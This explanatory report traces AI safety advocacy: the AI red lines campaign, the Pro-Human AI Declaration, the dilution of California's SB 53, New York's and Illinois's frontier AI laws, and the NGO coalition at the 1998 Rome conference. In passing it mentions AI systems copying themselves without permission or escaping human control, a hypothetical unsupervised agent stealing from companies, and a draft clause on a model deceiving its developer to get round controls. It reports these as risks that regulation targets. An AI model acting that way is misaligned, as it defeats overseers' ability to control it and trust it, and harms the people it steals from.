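If a coalition starts with ten demands, drops any that a new member rejects, and each new member has an 80% chance of accepting each demand, about three demands remain after five groups join and about one after ten. Real coalitions lose demands more slowly because they recruit groups that already hold similar views.

The coalition can keep more demands by making them vaguer. The start-ups might accept "regular independent review" in place of a yearly audit. But a legislature or agency will later have to decide what "regular" and "independent" mean, and the coalition may have less influence there than the companies.

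Sometimes it is better to drop a demand openly. Pietropaoli reports that in talks on a complaints procedure for economic and social rights, NGOs chose not to press states about their obligations outside their own borders, and they got the procedure. The landmine campaign largely avoided the problem by starting with a single demand. New members could either accept it or not join, so the campaign grew from six organisations to 1,300 without weakening its platform.

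### The call for AI red lines

On 22 September 2025, as the UN General Assembly met, a group of scientists, politicians and campaigners launched the Global Call for AI Red Lines. A *red line* here means an internationally agreed ban on an AI use or behaviour that is too dangerous to allow in any circumstances. The signatories asked governments to agree on such bans, with "robust enforcement mechanisms", by the end of 2026.

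Two nonprofits, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, manage the campaign. More than 300 prominent people and 90 organisations have signed. They include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the former presidents of Colombia and Ireland, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The Chinese signatories include the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and the AI company Z.ai. The chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign, as Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for 'red lines' on AI* noted at the launch.

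As in the invented example, this breadth made the call less specific. The campaign gives examples of possible red lines, such as AI control of nuclear launches, social scoring and systems that copy themselves without permission, but it endorses none of them. It leaves the definitions to "scientific-diplomatic dialogues". A government can therefore support the call without accepting any particular limit, and a delegate who wants to propose one has no agreed wording to use.

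The organisers set out a route to an agreement. First, they hoped that states would endorse initial red lines at the AI summit in India in February 2026. The campaign's account of its progress mentions a workshop in Delhi but no such endorsement. Next, they hoped that the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva in July, would define a set of red lines in its outcome document. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, named red lines as one of four priorities there, according to IISD, a research institute that reports on UN meetings. But UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* does not include prohibitions among the four areas in which the co-chairs saw agreement emerging: AI's promise and its wider implications, the divide between rich and poor countries, human rights and the protection of children, and the need for cooperation.

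The campaign's last planned step was a General Assembly resolution, or a joint statement by willing states, that would open treaty negotiations. In September President Trump told the Assembly that the United States "totally rejects" any global scheme to control AI, as Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026) reports. In November an Assembly committee passed an AI resolution by 79 votes to 57, with 42 abstentions, but Russia had proposed it and it mainly concerned access to the technology. CNews' *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026) describes clauses on helping developing countries and preventing a few companies and states from monopolising AI. By early December governments had not agreed on the red lines the campaign wanted.

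Some of the campaign's examples were in negotiated texts before it began in 2025, so it can't have put them there. UNESCO's 193 member states adopted a recommendation against social scoring and mass surveillance in 2021. In 2024, the EU's AI Act banned certain uses of AI, and the American and Chinese presidents agreed that humans should control nuclear weapons. The most plausible later match is on child safety. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* describes 2026 commitments by advanced economies to coordinate against AI-generated child sexual abuse material, one of the campaign's examples. Many other organisations had asked for the same thing, so the overlap is weak evidence of the campaign's influence.

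The red lines campaign has members and a secretariat but, unlike the landmine campaign, no committed group of states. Its organisers have met diplomats from more than twenty countries and held six workshops in six months, and such a group might grow out of these meetings. But no government has yet named a date for signing an agreement and offered to host the signing, as Canada's foreign minister did in 1996.

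### The Pro-Human AI Declaration

*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) comes from a politically much broader American coalition. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, published it on 4 March. Hardin (2026) explains in *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* that participants wrote it at several workshops and ratified it at a meeting in New Orleans.

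The organisations behind it include the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders, the conservative Institute for Family Studies and Progressive Democrats of America. Steve Bannon, a former strategist to President Trump, and Susan Rice, President Obama's former national security adviser, also endorsed it. No frontier developer is among the organisations.

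This coalition kept its demands as it grew by wording most of the declaration's 33 principles in general terms. One principle would prohibit superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers can build it safely and "strong public buy-in". The declaration does not specify who would judge either condition. A socialist and a libertarian could both endorse other principles, such as sharing AI's benefits broadly, while supporting opposite laws. A few principles are specific enough to put in a bill, including criminal penalties for executives responsible for prohibited systems aimed at children, and members are most likely to disagree about these. The Project Liberty Institute signed but noted publicly that some of the provisions on liability and competition would need more work.

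This vagueness also makes the declaration's influence hard to establish. The declaration calls for an off-switch for powerful systems, and Governor Newsom's later executive order raised one as a possibility, but SB 1047 had already included an off-switch requirement. The declaration also calls for independent oversight, and Illinois now requires outside audits, but the principle doesn't specify who should audit what, or how often. Researchers therefore have no distinctive wording to trace from the declaration into a statute.

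The coalition doesn't give legislators any text to introduce, but it may be more useful as political cover. A Republican can point to the evangelical leaders who support it, and a Democrat can point to the unions. In a poll of 1,004 likely voters that accompanied the declaration, 69% wanted superintelligence prohibited until proven safe. The Future of Life Institute also started an advertising campaign of up to $8 million in five states.

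### Present harms and catastrophic risk

Advocates often disagree about which dangers to address first. Some focus on catastrophes such as engineered pandemics or AI that escapes human control. They argue mainly that such an event might be irreversible, so governments can't wait until after one to regulate, as they have with many other technologies. The red lines signatories add that control will become harder as companies give AI systems more autonomy.

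Other groups focus on harms that people already suffer, such as mass surveillance and the misuse of AI in policing and welfare. They can name victims and often the institution responsible. The right remedy may also differ. A safety group usually asks how to make a system safe, while a rights group may ask whether a police force should use it at all.

The two camps can also differ over how far to trust governments. Preventing catastrophe generally requires giving the state more power to inspect and stop AI projects. In CIVICUS's *Advocating for AI Accountability and Governance*, Disha Verma of the Tech Global Institute warns that new regulatory powers are dangerous in India because the government would use them to conduct surveillance and curb free speech. Verma also sees danger in leaving companies unregulated, so the disagreement is about what kind of regulation to have.

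Funding adds to the tension. Verma says funders readily support work on safety institutes, "red lines and guardrails", but not research arguing that a public service should do without AI. This is one person's experience, not grant data, but many groups in the CIVICUS survey named a lack of funds and skilled staff as an obstacle. Only 17% of the groups surveyed said they tried to influence how AI is developed, used or regulated.

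Red lines are one issue that has nevertheless brought the camps together. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026) treats human rights alongside loss of control and biological weapons. The Global Digital Rights Coalition (2026), from the other camp, asked the UN Dialogue to recommend prohibitions. After the meeting, it and several other civil society networks requested specific prohibitions, according to CADE's *Civil society read‑out report on inaugural United Nations Global Dialogue*.

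The networks asked for bans on biometric mass surveillance, social scoring, manipulative design, AI that uses lethal force, and AI that increases chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats. The red lines campaign says that six subjects came up at every one of its workshops: the same weapons threats, autonomous weapons, mass manipulation, loss of control, offensive hacking and children's safety. Only the weapons threats, autonomous weapons and manipulation are on both lists. A joint platform limited to those three would omit surveillance, which matters most to many rights groups, and loss of control, which matters most to many safety groups.

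The Pro-Human AI Declaration took the opposite approach and included both camps' priorities, from superintelligence to data privacy and addictive chatbots. That works for a statement of principles because nobody has to choose among the priorities, but when negotiating a bill, the members would have to decide which to give up first.

### How far the landmine comparison goes

The red lines campaign cites the landmine treaty as proof that middle-sized countries and civil society can create binding rules without the major powers. The comparison is fair for procedure, but AI differs from landmines in ways that affect the outcome.

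The landmine campaign argued that mines' limited military value was not worth the harm to civilians, and it found generals who agreed. Mines were also cheap and simple, so a ban threatened little revenue. But the most capable AI models are worth a great deal to the companies that sell them and to governments that hope to gain an advantage over rivals. On AI, Trump told the General Assembly, "We're going to encourage it, not rein it in."

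A mine also has only one purpose, whereas the same AI model can repair software and attack it. Some red lines would therefore restrict AI companies much more than others. Banning social scoring or AI control of nuclear launches would not affect most of the industry, and governments have already accepted limits of that kind. Banning systems that can significantly improve themselves without human authorisation could restrict how companies develop their next models. The landmine precedent is therefore a better guide to bans on particular uses than to bans on capabilities.

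Participation also matters more for an AI treaty than it did for the mine ban treaty. Almost every army used mines, so each country that signed gave something up, and the treaty could protect civilians even without the United States, Russia and China. Only a few countries have frontier AI developers, so a treaty without the United States and China would leave most of those developers unconstrained unless its members barred non-compliant models from their markets.

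Finally, the landmine campaign could show the public photographs of people who had lost limbs, while a campaign to prevent a future AI catastrophe has no victims to show. Campaigns on children and chatbots are closer to the landmine case, and parents' groups such as Parents RISE! and David's Legacy Foundation are among the declaration's supporters.

Autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human control, allow a more direct comparison with landmines, because states are discussing them in the same consensus forum that the landmine campaign abandoned. Before a conference in Geneva in November 2026, seven countries proposed opening negotiations on binding rules. Two of them, Austria and Belgium, had helped lead the landmine process. The Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reports that the conference agreed only to keep working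 on a possible accord until 2028. Activists blamed Russia and the United States for blocking stronger language. The seven could start separate talks, as Canada did on landmines. But militaries expect much more from these weapons than they did from landmines, so fewer governments may be willing to give them up.

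## Drafting: model text and sponsored bills

The coalitions behind the red lines call and the Pro-Human AI Declaration left the legal wording to others. Some advocates write it themselves and look for a legislator to introduce it. Three advocacy groups sponsored SB 53, the first US state law specifically on frontier AI safety, and much of its text has since become law in New York and Illinois.

### What a draft is worth

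A finished bill does more than save legislative staff time. An office may introduce one that it would never have found time to write.

The drafter also chooses the definitions. Suppose an AI agent, acting without human supervision, steals $1 million from each of 2,000 companies over a year. A July 2025 draft of SB 53 counted damage from "a single incident, scheme, or course of conduct" towards its $1 billion threshold for catastrophic risk, so the thefts could have counted together. The signed law counts only damage from "a single incident". A developer could argue that each theft was a separate incident, far below the threshold.

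Opponents rarely have time to contest a whole draft. If a bill has 40 provisions and opponents can seriously fight over ten and win six, the other 34 stay as the advocate wrote them. If the opponents had written the first draft, the same limit on the advocate would have left 34 provisions as the opponents wanted. Fan and Yao's count of comments on environmental rules suggests that real drafts also go largely unchallenged. But opponents usually contest the provisions that matter most, so the number that survive overstates how much the drafter has kept.

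### Sponsored bills in California

In California, the legislator who introduces a bill is its *author*. An outside organisation that writes a bill and finds an author for it can appear as its *sponsor* in the analyses that legislative staff prepare. Kroeger (2022), in *Groups as Lawmakers*, used these analyses to study bills from 1993 to 2014. Sponsored bills made up 40% of those introduced and over 60% of those that became law. Dividing each group's share of laws by its share of bills shows how much better the sponsored bills did:

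(0.60 ÷ 0.40) ÷ (0.40 ÷ 0.60) = 2.25

A sponsored bill was therefore more than twice as likely to become law as an unsponsored one.

Journalists have also found that sponsored bills pass more often than others. According to the Columbia Journalism Review, the *San Jose Mercury News* counted more than 1,800 sponsored bills in the 2007–08 session, which made up about 39% of all bills and 60% of those that became law. Roughly half of the sponsored bills became law, against about 20% of the bills that legislators wrote alone, according to California Healthline's *Lobbyists Sponsor Almost 40% of Bills in Calif. Legislature*. For KQED's *Bills Sponsored in Sacramento by Outside Groups Usually Become Law*, reporters searched 20,214 bill analyses from 2013–14 for variations of "sponsored by". They found 712 sponsored bills, of which 67% became law, compared with 43% of all bills. All but four of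 the state's 120 legislators had carried at least one sponsored bill.

These counts are probably too low, because naming a sponsor is voluntary. A former assemblyman told KQED that nobody wants to admit an outsider wrote the bill. But legislators do sometimes name unpopular sponsors, such as the tobacco company R.J. Reynolds, which appears as the sponsor of a bill from the 2001–02 session.

The gap in success rates doesn't show how much the drafting helped. Organisations may prefer to sponsor bills that already have good prospects. Kroeger still found a significant link between sponsorship and passage after matching sponsored bills with similar unsponsored ones, but matching accounts only for characteristics that researchers can measure. Sponsors also recruit supporters, plan the message and choose the legislator, so the figures reflect the whole campaign.

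Newer legislators seem to rely most on sponsors. Kroeger found that legislators carried fewer sponsored bills as they gained experience. In KQED's data, 464 of the 712 bills started in the Assembly, which had more newcomers than the Senate.

### Copied bills across the country

Elsewhere in the United States, advocates often write one *model bill* and offer it to legislators in many states. The best-known supplier is the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), which brings conservative legislators together with companies. *Who Passes Business's "Model Bills"?* (Hertel-Fernandez, 2014) found that the legislators who use ALEC's models are those who lack the time and resources to develop laws themselves, especially if they already sympathise with business.

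The evidence came from leaked ALEC documents. In an article for the LSE (2014), Hertel-Fernandez describes recording which states enacted ALEC bills in 1995 and which legislators wrote and sponsored them. The leaked model bills show in full what a lobby wanted, which researchers can only guess at from public laws. *Capturing Business Power Across the States with Text Reuse* extends the approach by comparing nearly 1,000 leaked proposals with state legislation from 1995 to 2013.

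States also copy one another's laws. *Copy and Paste Lawmaking* (Hansen, Jansa and Gray) followed 12 policies through the 50 states between 1982 and 2014 and measured how closely each new law matched earlier ones. Less professional legislatures copied more, most likely because they had less money for staff. Another study, published in summary by the LSE (2015), found that on two issues legislators tended to draw on interest groups' models rather than other states' laws. When one state appears to have copied another, both may therefore have used a model from the same outside organisation.

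The largest count comes from a two-year investigation that *USA Today*, the *Arizona Republic* and the Center for Public Integrity published in 2019. The Center for Public Integrity's *About this report* explains the method:

1. Reporters collected more than 2,100 model bills from interest groups' websites, news coverage and interviews.
2. They obtained nearly a million bills, most of them introduced between 2010 and October 2018.
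3. A program compared a model with a bill only if the two shared a keyword, such as "guns", and a run of at least six words, ignoring differences in word endings.
4. It scored each pair out of 100, based on the longest shared passage and the number of shared runs of five or more and ten or more words.
5. The two newspapers counted only bills that scored 80 or higher.

They found at least 10,000 bills copied almost entirely from model bills. More than 2,100 of these became law, and more than 4,000 of the 10,000 benefited industry, according to the Center for Public Integrity. One ALEC model bill, the Asbestos Transparency Act, made it harder for people with asbestos-related cancer to sue companies. Legislators introduced it in at least 32 states, and 12 enacted it.

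The reporters also interviewed more than 50 legislators who had sponsored copied bills, and about half knew the text came from model legislation. Thomas Murt of Pennsylvania had signed on to 72 copied bills without knowing where they came from, because colleagues there ask for support with short memos that leave out the text and its source.

The count leaves out models that groups keep private and bills that borrow an idea in new words. The reporters estimated that another 10,000 bills below the cutoff were probably copied. But matching text doesn't show what would have happened without the model. About a fifth of the copied bills became law, which is little evidence of the value of copying unless we know how often similar bills that legislators wrote themselves passed. A match can also occur because an organisation based its model on an existing law.

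Hertel-Fernandez told the reporters that ALEC's success depends on its relationships with legislators as well as its model bills. It approaches legislators when they are first elected and invites them to events every year. Progressive groups that offered model bills without building such relationships did less well.

### SB 1047 and the expert report

Senator Scott Wiener's first attempt at an AI safety law, SB 1047, covered models that used more than 10²⁶ operations and cost over $100 million to train. Before training such a model, a developer would have needed a safety plan and a way to shut the model down completely. The bill would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, required outside audits and created a state board to update the rules. If a model caused serious harm, the developer could have owed up to 10% of the cost of the computing used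 to train it, or 30% for a repeat offence.

In his veto message, Governor Newsom objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might become just as dangerous. He also wanted rules based on evidence about how AI systems were developing. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, the Carnegie Endowment's president Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and the Berkeley dean Jennifer Chayes led the working group that wrote his expert report.

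The report, published in June 2025, gave Wiener recommendations that the governor could hardly dismiss. By July, SB 53 required developers to publish their safety plans, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers, all subjects the working group had advised on. In its letter of support, Anthropic described the bill as putting the group's principle of "trust but verify" into practice.

Opponents also used the report. It cautioned against using developers' size to decide which ones to cover, because small companies can build influential and risky models, but SB 53 used size anyway. The business associations CalChamber, CCIA and TechNet quoted the warning in a joint letter asking for changes. The group had also emphasised independent evaluation, but the final law does not require audits.

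### What SB 53 lost

The bill's sponsors were Encode Justice, a youth-led group that campaigns on AI; the Secure AI Project, a safety nonprofit; and Economic Security California Action, which campaigns on economic policy. More than 50 organisations supported it, including unions, children's advocates and Anthropic.

Staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analyzed the bill in *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) in July. The committee's September analysis lists the main changes since then. The table compares the strongest drafts of that summer with the law Newsom signed on 29 September.

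| Provision | Summer 2025 drafts | Signed law |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum penalty | $10 million | $1 million per violation |
| Outside audit | Yearly from 2030 | None |
| Risk assessments of models used inside the company | Published | Confidential summaries to the state's Office of Emergency Services |
| Protected whistleblowers | Employees and contractors | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents |
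| Theft of or tampering with model weights | Always reportable | Reportable if it causes death or injury |
| Annual revenue at which the main duties apply | $100 million | $500 million |
| Developers below that revenue | Exempt | Basic transparency reports, incident reporting and whistleblower protection |
| Casualties that make a risk "catastrophic" | More than 100 | More than 50 |
| Local rules on frontier models | Allowed | Overridden |

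The changes in the two rows on smaller developers and casualties strengthened the law, but most of the others weakened it. A $1 million penalty is less than 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company subject to the main duties, although a company could pay penalties for several violations.

The loss of contractor protection is easy to miss, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* still lists contractors as protected. Developers often hire outside specialists to test their models, so the change leaves out some of the people best placed to spot problems. The confidentiality of internal-use assessments matters because companies may use their most capable models internally for months before releasing them. Officials now receive summaries of the risks, but the public and independent researchers do not.

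There is good evidence that opponents of the bill prompted these cuts. The September analysis, written at the time, states that legislators narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns". In their letter, CalChamber, CCIA and TechNet thanked Wiener for recent improvements but still opposed the bill unless he made further changes. Among other changes, they asked for a 60-day period in which companies could correct a violation before facing a penalty, but did not get it.

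It is harder to say how much the sponsors had lost, because they may never have written the audit duty or the $100 million revenue test. Neither was in the text of 8 July, and the committee proposed both later that month. The sponsors did give up three parts of SB 1047: the shutdown requirement, the ban on releasing dangerous models and the state board. They still gained more than they would have had with no law, including a published safety plan that a developer must follow, incident reports, legal protection for some whistleblowers and a plan for a public computing cluster called CalCompute.

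The major developers already did much of this, but Anthropic wrote that without a legal duty, competition could tempt companies to cut back their safety programmes. On that view, the sponsors' main achievement was to make existing practice harder to abandon.

The public documents don't show which sentences the sponsors wrote. Wiener had already introduced a bill on the same subject, and the governor's working group had recommended much of the new one, so some version might have passed without the sponsors. To establish their influence on the text, a researcher would need their drafts and their correspondence with Wiener's office.

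The cuts to the incident definition had consequences within a year. In the July draft, a model that deceived its developer to get round controls outside a test was reportable, with no need to also show catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena found the catastrophic risk condition the most arguable one in the Hugging Face case. The draft also covered loss of control that damaged property, even if nobody was hurt. OpenAI could still have disputed whether the attack qualified, but it would have had fewer grounds.

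### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 12 June 2025, before SB 53 was finalized. Assemblymember Alex Bores's bill drew on SB 1047 and kept some provisions that Wiener had given up. It set penalties of up to $10 million, and up to $30 million for repeat violations. These amounts equal SB 1047's percentages applied to a $100 million training run, so the drafters may have converted the percentages into fixed sums.

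Governor Kathy Hochul signed a very different text on 19 December. Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* covers the bill that the legislature passed, and Gluck's later comparison of the two states' laws covers the signed version.

| Provision | Passed in June | Signed in December |
|---|---|---|
| Release of dangerous models | Banned if it creates an unreasonable risk of critical harm | No ban |
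| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Test of developer size | Over $100 million spent on computing for training | Over $500 million in annual revenue for the main duties |
| Smaller models trained on a frontier model's outputs | Covered if the computing cost over $5 million | No separate rule |
| Casualty threshold | 100 or more | More than 50 |
| Transparency report for each new model | Not required | Required |
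| Incident deadline | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Supervision | Attorney general and homeland security division receive reports | An office in the Department of Financial Services, with power to make rules |

The signed New York act has the same definition of catastrophic risk as SB 53 and nearly the same list of contents for a safety framework. One of the few differences is that the framework must describe how a developer "handles" each subject in New York and how it "approaches" each subject in California.

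New York ended up with California's wording even though it has one of the better-staffed legislatures in the country and had already written its own bill. The research on copied bills would not have predicted this, and a lack of drafting capacity can't explain it. A desire for matching rules is a better explanation.

Hochul brought in the Californian text through *chapter amendments*, changes that a New York governor negotiates with the legislature when signing a bill. The legislature had already passed stronger wording, so the push to match California's law evidently came from the governor. It is less clear who persuaded Hochul. Newsom had promoted SB 53 as a blueprint for other states, and developers that already had to comply with it stood to save money if New York's law matched. Gluck compares the texts but does not trace who lobbied for them.

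The alignment weakened some provisions but strengthened others. It halved the casualty threshold and added the transparency report. It also removed a test that held a developer responsible for harm inflicted by someone else only if, among other conditions, that person's conduct was a foreseeable and probable result of the developer's activities. New York kept its shorter incident deadline and gave its regulator rulemaking power similar to what the summer drafts of SB 53 would have given California's attorney general. Large developers must also file ownership statements and pay for the office that supervises them.

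### Illinois, Michigan and Massachusetts

Illinois was the third state to pass such a law. Its Senate approved SB 315 by 52 votes to 5 in May 2026 (Schweikert, *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*, 2026), and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026. The law closely follows the Californian and New York texts, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Illinois legislators took the stricter version wherever those two states differed on the points below, and added a duty that neither had.

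| Provision | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary incident deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No | Yes |
| Company disclosure statements | No | Yes | Yes |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes, from 2028 |

The audit duty had been in SB 1047 and in a draft of SB 53, and California dropped it both times. In the SB 53 draft, California's committee had set the duty to start in 2030 to give the new industry of AI auditors time to grow. Illinois's version starts two years earlier. A working group of Illinois lawmakers looked into whether suitable firms already existed. Representative Daniel Didech, the bill's House sponsor, told Schweikert that specialist firms and large accounting companies could do the work, so legislators were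 "comfortable keeping it in the bill".

Secure AI, which supported the audit clause, appears to be the same group that co-sponsored SB 53. If so, it secured a provision in Illinois that had failed in California. A group that works in several states can keep offering rejected wording until a legislature accepts it. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) notes that auditors under the clause check only whether companies meet their own standards. A developer with a weak safety framework could therefore pass.

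Lawyers disagree about when the whistleblower provisions of Illinois's frontier AI law take effect. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) gives January 2027, while the National Law Review lists January 2028.

Legislators in Michigan and Massachusetts also proposed frontier AI bills, but neither state had enacted one when Illinois became the third state to do so. Copying a text makes a bill easier to introduce, but passing it still takes a majority and a governor's signature.

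### Floor or ceiling?

Each state can legally set stricter rules than the others. California's SB 53, for example, doesn't stop New York from setting a shorter deadline or Illinois from requiring audits, so a developer that operates in all three states has to meet the strictest version of each duty. WTOP News reports that lawmakers estimate the three states have about 20% of the country's population but 40% of its AI market. Davis Wright Tremaine describes the result as a de facto national standard, since developers will use the same models across the country. That standard would lose much of its force if Congress overrode state laws.

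SB 53 also bars California's cities and counties from making their own rules for frontier models. The state's Office of Emergency Services may accept a federal law in place of SB 53's requirements only if that law is at least as strict.

The political effect of reusing California's text differed between New York and Illinois. In New York, it limited how strict the law became on the most important points. The legislature had voted for a ban on releasing dangerous models and for penalties ten times higher, and the governor replaced both with California's milder wording. In Illinois, legislators used the same text as a minimum and added an audit. Timing may explain part of this difference. New York's governor was comparing an untested bill with a law that another governor had just signed, while Illinois's legislators could treat two existing laws as settled and argue only about the additions.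 This explanation is plausible, but two cases are too few to confirm it.

Copying also spreads a text's weaknesses. New York adopted California's definition of a critical safety incident along with the rest. An attack like the one on Hugging Face would therefore raise much the same argument in New York over whether the developer had to report it.

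## Caucuses inside negotiations and legislatures

New York copied a flawed incident definition from California. Catching such a clause in time requires people who follow one issue through the whole text and can get the wording changed. Caucuses do this work, whether their members are advocates at a negotiation or legislators.

Advocates in a caucus at a negotiation can't formally propose amendments or vote on them, so they find the clauses that affect their issue, agree on better wording, persuade a friendly government to propose it and then seek support from other governments. Legislators in a caucus can introduce a bill and vote on it themselves, but in the US Congress a committee normally decides whether the bill goes any further. The caucus therefore has to win over the committee or the party leaders who control the timetable.

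The most developed example of caucuses inside a negotiation is the 1998 Rome conference that created the International Criminal Court. The court tries individuals, including heads of state, for genocide, war crimes and crimes against humanity.

### How the Rome coalition worked

In 1994 the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, drafted a statute for the International Criminal Court and recommended a conference to adopt it. France, the United Kingdom and the United States objected, and the UN General Assembly set up a committee to study the draft instead. William Pace, who ran the World Federalist Movement, a small New York group that favours a stronger UN, was one of the few advocates following the debate. In *The Role of Non-Governmental Organizations*, Pace recalls that these advocates feared they had lost a unique opportunity, partly because they had not coordinated.

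In February 1995 about thirty organisations formed the Coalition for an International Criminal Court, with the landmine campaign as one of their models. They kept its mandate as simple as possible, because disagreements over detail had broken up other coalitions. At first, members had to agree only that the court should be effective, just and independent. Everyone could accept the World Federalists as the secretariat because, unlike the big human rights groups, they did not already hold strong views on particular clauses.

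By the time the conference opened on 15 June 1998, the coalition had more than 800 members, and 236 of them sent people to Rome. Glasius, in *The International Criminal Court*, notes that this made it far larger than any government's delegation. It divided the work among three kinds of group:

- Regional caucuses lobbied the governments of their own part of the world.
- Issue caucuses followed gender, children, victims, peace and religious concerns through the whole statute.
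- Twelve teams each shadowed the government talks on one set of articles and wrote daily reports, which delegates could read too.

Glasius thinks the daily reports were perhaps the most effective part of this. A small delegation couldn't attend every parallel meeting, but it could read in the reports what it had missed. Many of the important sessions were closed to NGOs, but the officials who chaired them often described the debates to the shadow teams afterwards. Most of those officials came from the Like-Minded Group, an alliance of governments that wanted a strong court. The group had 62 members by the time of the conference and held eleven of the fifteen posts coordinating parts of the negotiation.

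Some advocates worked inside the delegations. The Italian group No Peace Without Justice provided experts to governments such as Sierra Leone's and Bosnia's. The Solomon Islands engaged a law professor, Andrew Clapham, who sought to have the court try companies as well as people. As a member of the delegation, he could propose wording, but few other governments supported the idea, and it failed.

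The smaller caucuses had mixed results. The Children's Caucus got people under 18 exempted from prosecution. It also wanted the statute to make recruiting child soldiers a war crime, but the statute did so only for children under 15. The Faith-Based Caucus wrote its own preamble because it found the official draft uninspiring. Governments didn't adopt the caucus's version, but Samoan diplomats who coordinated the preamble talks said most of its concepts appeared in the final text in different words.

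### The prosecutor

Under the 1994 draft, only governments and the UN Security Council could start an investigation. Amnesty International pointed out that governments rarely use their existing rights to file human rights complaints against one another, so the court might have very few cases. It recommended letting the prosecutor open investigations independently. In April 1996 a UN press release described speakers at the preparatory talks as "almost unanimous" in opposing this, but the 1998 statute gave the prosecutor that power.

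Governments supplied the compromises that made this possible. Opponents said they feared a politically motivated prosecutor, so Argentina proposed in 1997 that a panel of judges should have to approve any investigation the prosecutor started alone. Under the 1994 draft, the court needed the Security Council's permission to prosecute a case connected with a crisis the Council was handling, so any of the five permanent members could veto the case. Singapore proposed that the Council should instead have to vote to stop a case, so that a veto would let the prosecution continue. In the version governments adopted, each such vote suspends a case for twelve months.

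The NGOs made the independent prosecutor look both moderate and popular. Some of them asked that victims be allowed to start cases, which made a prosecutor with that power seem less radical. When the United States published a paper in Rome opposing an independent prosecutor, the Lawyers Committee for Human Rights produced a 28-page rebuttal within two days. Richard Goldstone and Louise Arbour, who had served as prosecutors of the UN's Yugoslavia tribunal, argued from experience that a prosecutor was more likely to be too weak than too powerful.

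The coalition's teams also recorded what each government said on the main disputes and published the totals as "virtual votes". Over two days in late June, 54 governments spoke in favour of an independent prosecutor. In the last count, 63 were in favour and 13 against, or 83% support. Delegates faxed the results to their capitals. Richard Dicker of Human Rights Watch called the counting the NGOs' greatest single contribution, because it encouraged hesitant governments by showing how many others agreed with them.

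The percentages can mislead because they cover only the governments that spoke. About 160 attended the conference, so 63 was well short of half. But according to Dicker, governments lacked the capacity to produce such figures themselves, and the totals drew attention away from the few powerful states that usually dominate such talks.

Glasius concludes that the statute would not have included the prosecutor's independence without the campaign. The conference's Canadian chair, Philippe Kirsch, and a colleague listed it among the features that might not have appeared "without concerted NGO insistence". Kirsch was a sympathetic witness, since he wanted much the same kind of court as the NGOs, but the order of events supports the claim. Amnesty made its recommendation in 1994, and the first governments raised the idea, very cautiously, in August 1995. Britain's change of position was also important,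 but it followed the election of a new government in 1997, which the coalition had nothing to do with.

### Universal jurisdiction

The coalition also wanted *universal jurisdiction*, which would let the court try the worst crimes wherever they happened and whoever committed them, without any government's consent. Suppose a soldier from country A takes part in a massacre in country B. Some of the victims are citizens of country C, and police later arrest the soldier in country D. The proposals differed over which of these countries would have to consent, either by joining the court or by accepting its authority for that one case.

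| Proposal | Consent needed |
|---|---|
| Germany | None |
| South Korea | Any one of A, B, C or D |
| United Kingdom | B and D, or in another version B alone |
| United States | A |
| France, in 1997 | All four |
| Adopted statute | A or B |

South Korea's proposal would have given the court nearly as much reach as Germany's, since the consent of the country holding a suspect would have been enough. The proposal failed even though, in the coalition's final count, 85% of the governments that spoke supported it, slightly more than supported the independent prosecutor.

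The decision moved to meetings that the shadow teams couldn't follow. On 15 July, two days before the conference ended, the Security Council's five permanent members agreed on a joint package. It would have required the consent of the country where the crime happened, let a suspect's government withhold a case by declaring the crime an official act, and allowed countries to opt out for war crimes and crimes against humanity for renewable ten-year periods. Other European governments disliked the package, and most backed a German counter-proposal that restored South Korea's rule. Kirsch then wrote a take-it-or-leave-it text that kept two of South Korea's four options. Pace knew that the five members were meeting but not what they proposed, and even the head of Spain's delegation complained publicly about the secrecy.

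The NGOs had also been slow to make this demand clear. From 1994 Amnesty asked for "inherent" jurisdiction, which some took to mean that a country accepted the court's authority automatically when it joined, and others that no consent was necessary. Amnesty and the Lawyers Committee did not explicitly ask for universal jurisdiction until May 1998, a month before the conference. By the conference's last week, the Lawyers Committee and Human Rights Watch were giving South Korea's proposal qualified support.

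But better preparation might not have been enough. The panel of judges that Argentina proposed met the stated objection to an independent prosecutor and left the prosecutor with most of the power. On jurisdiction, however, the United States objected to the court trying citizens of countries that had not joined, and any rule broad enough to satisfy the NGOs would have allowed such trials. The adopted rule still allowed them when the crime took place in a member country, and the United States voted against the statute.

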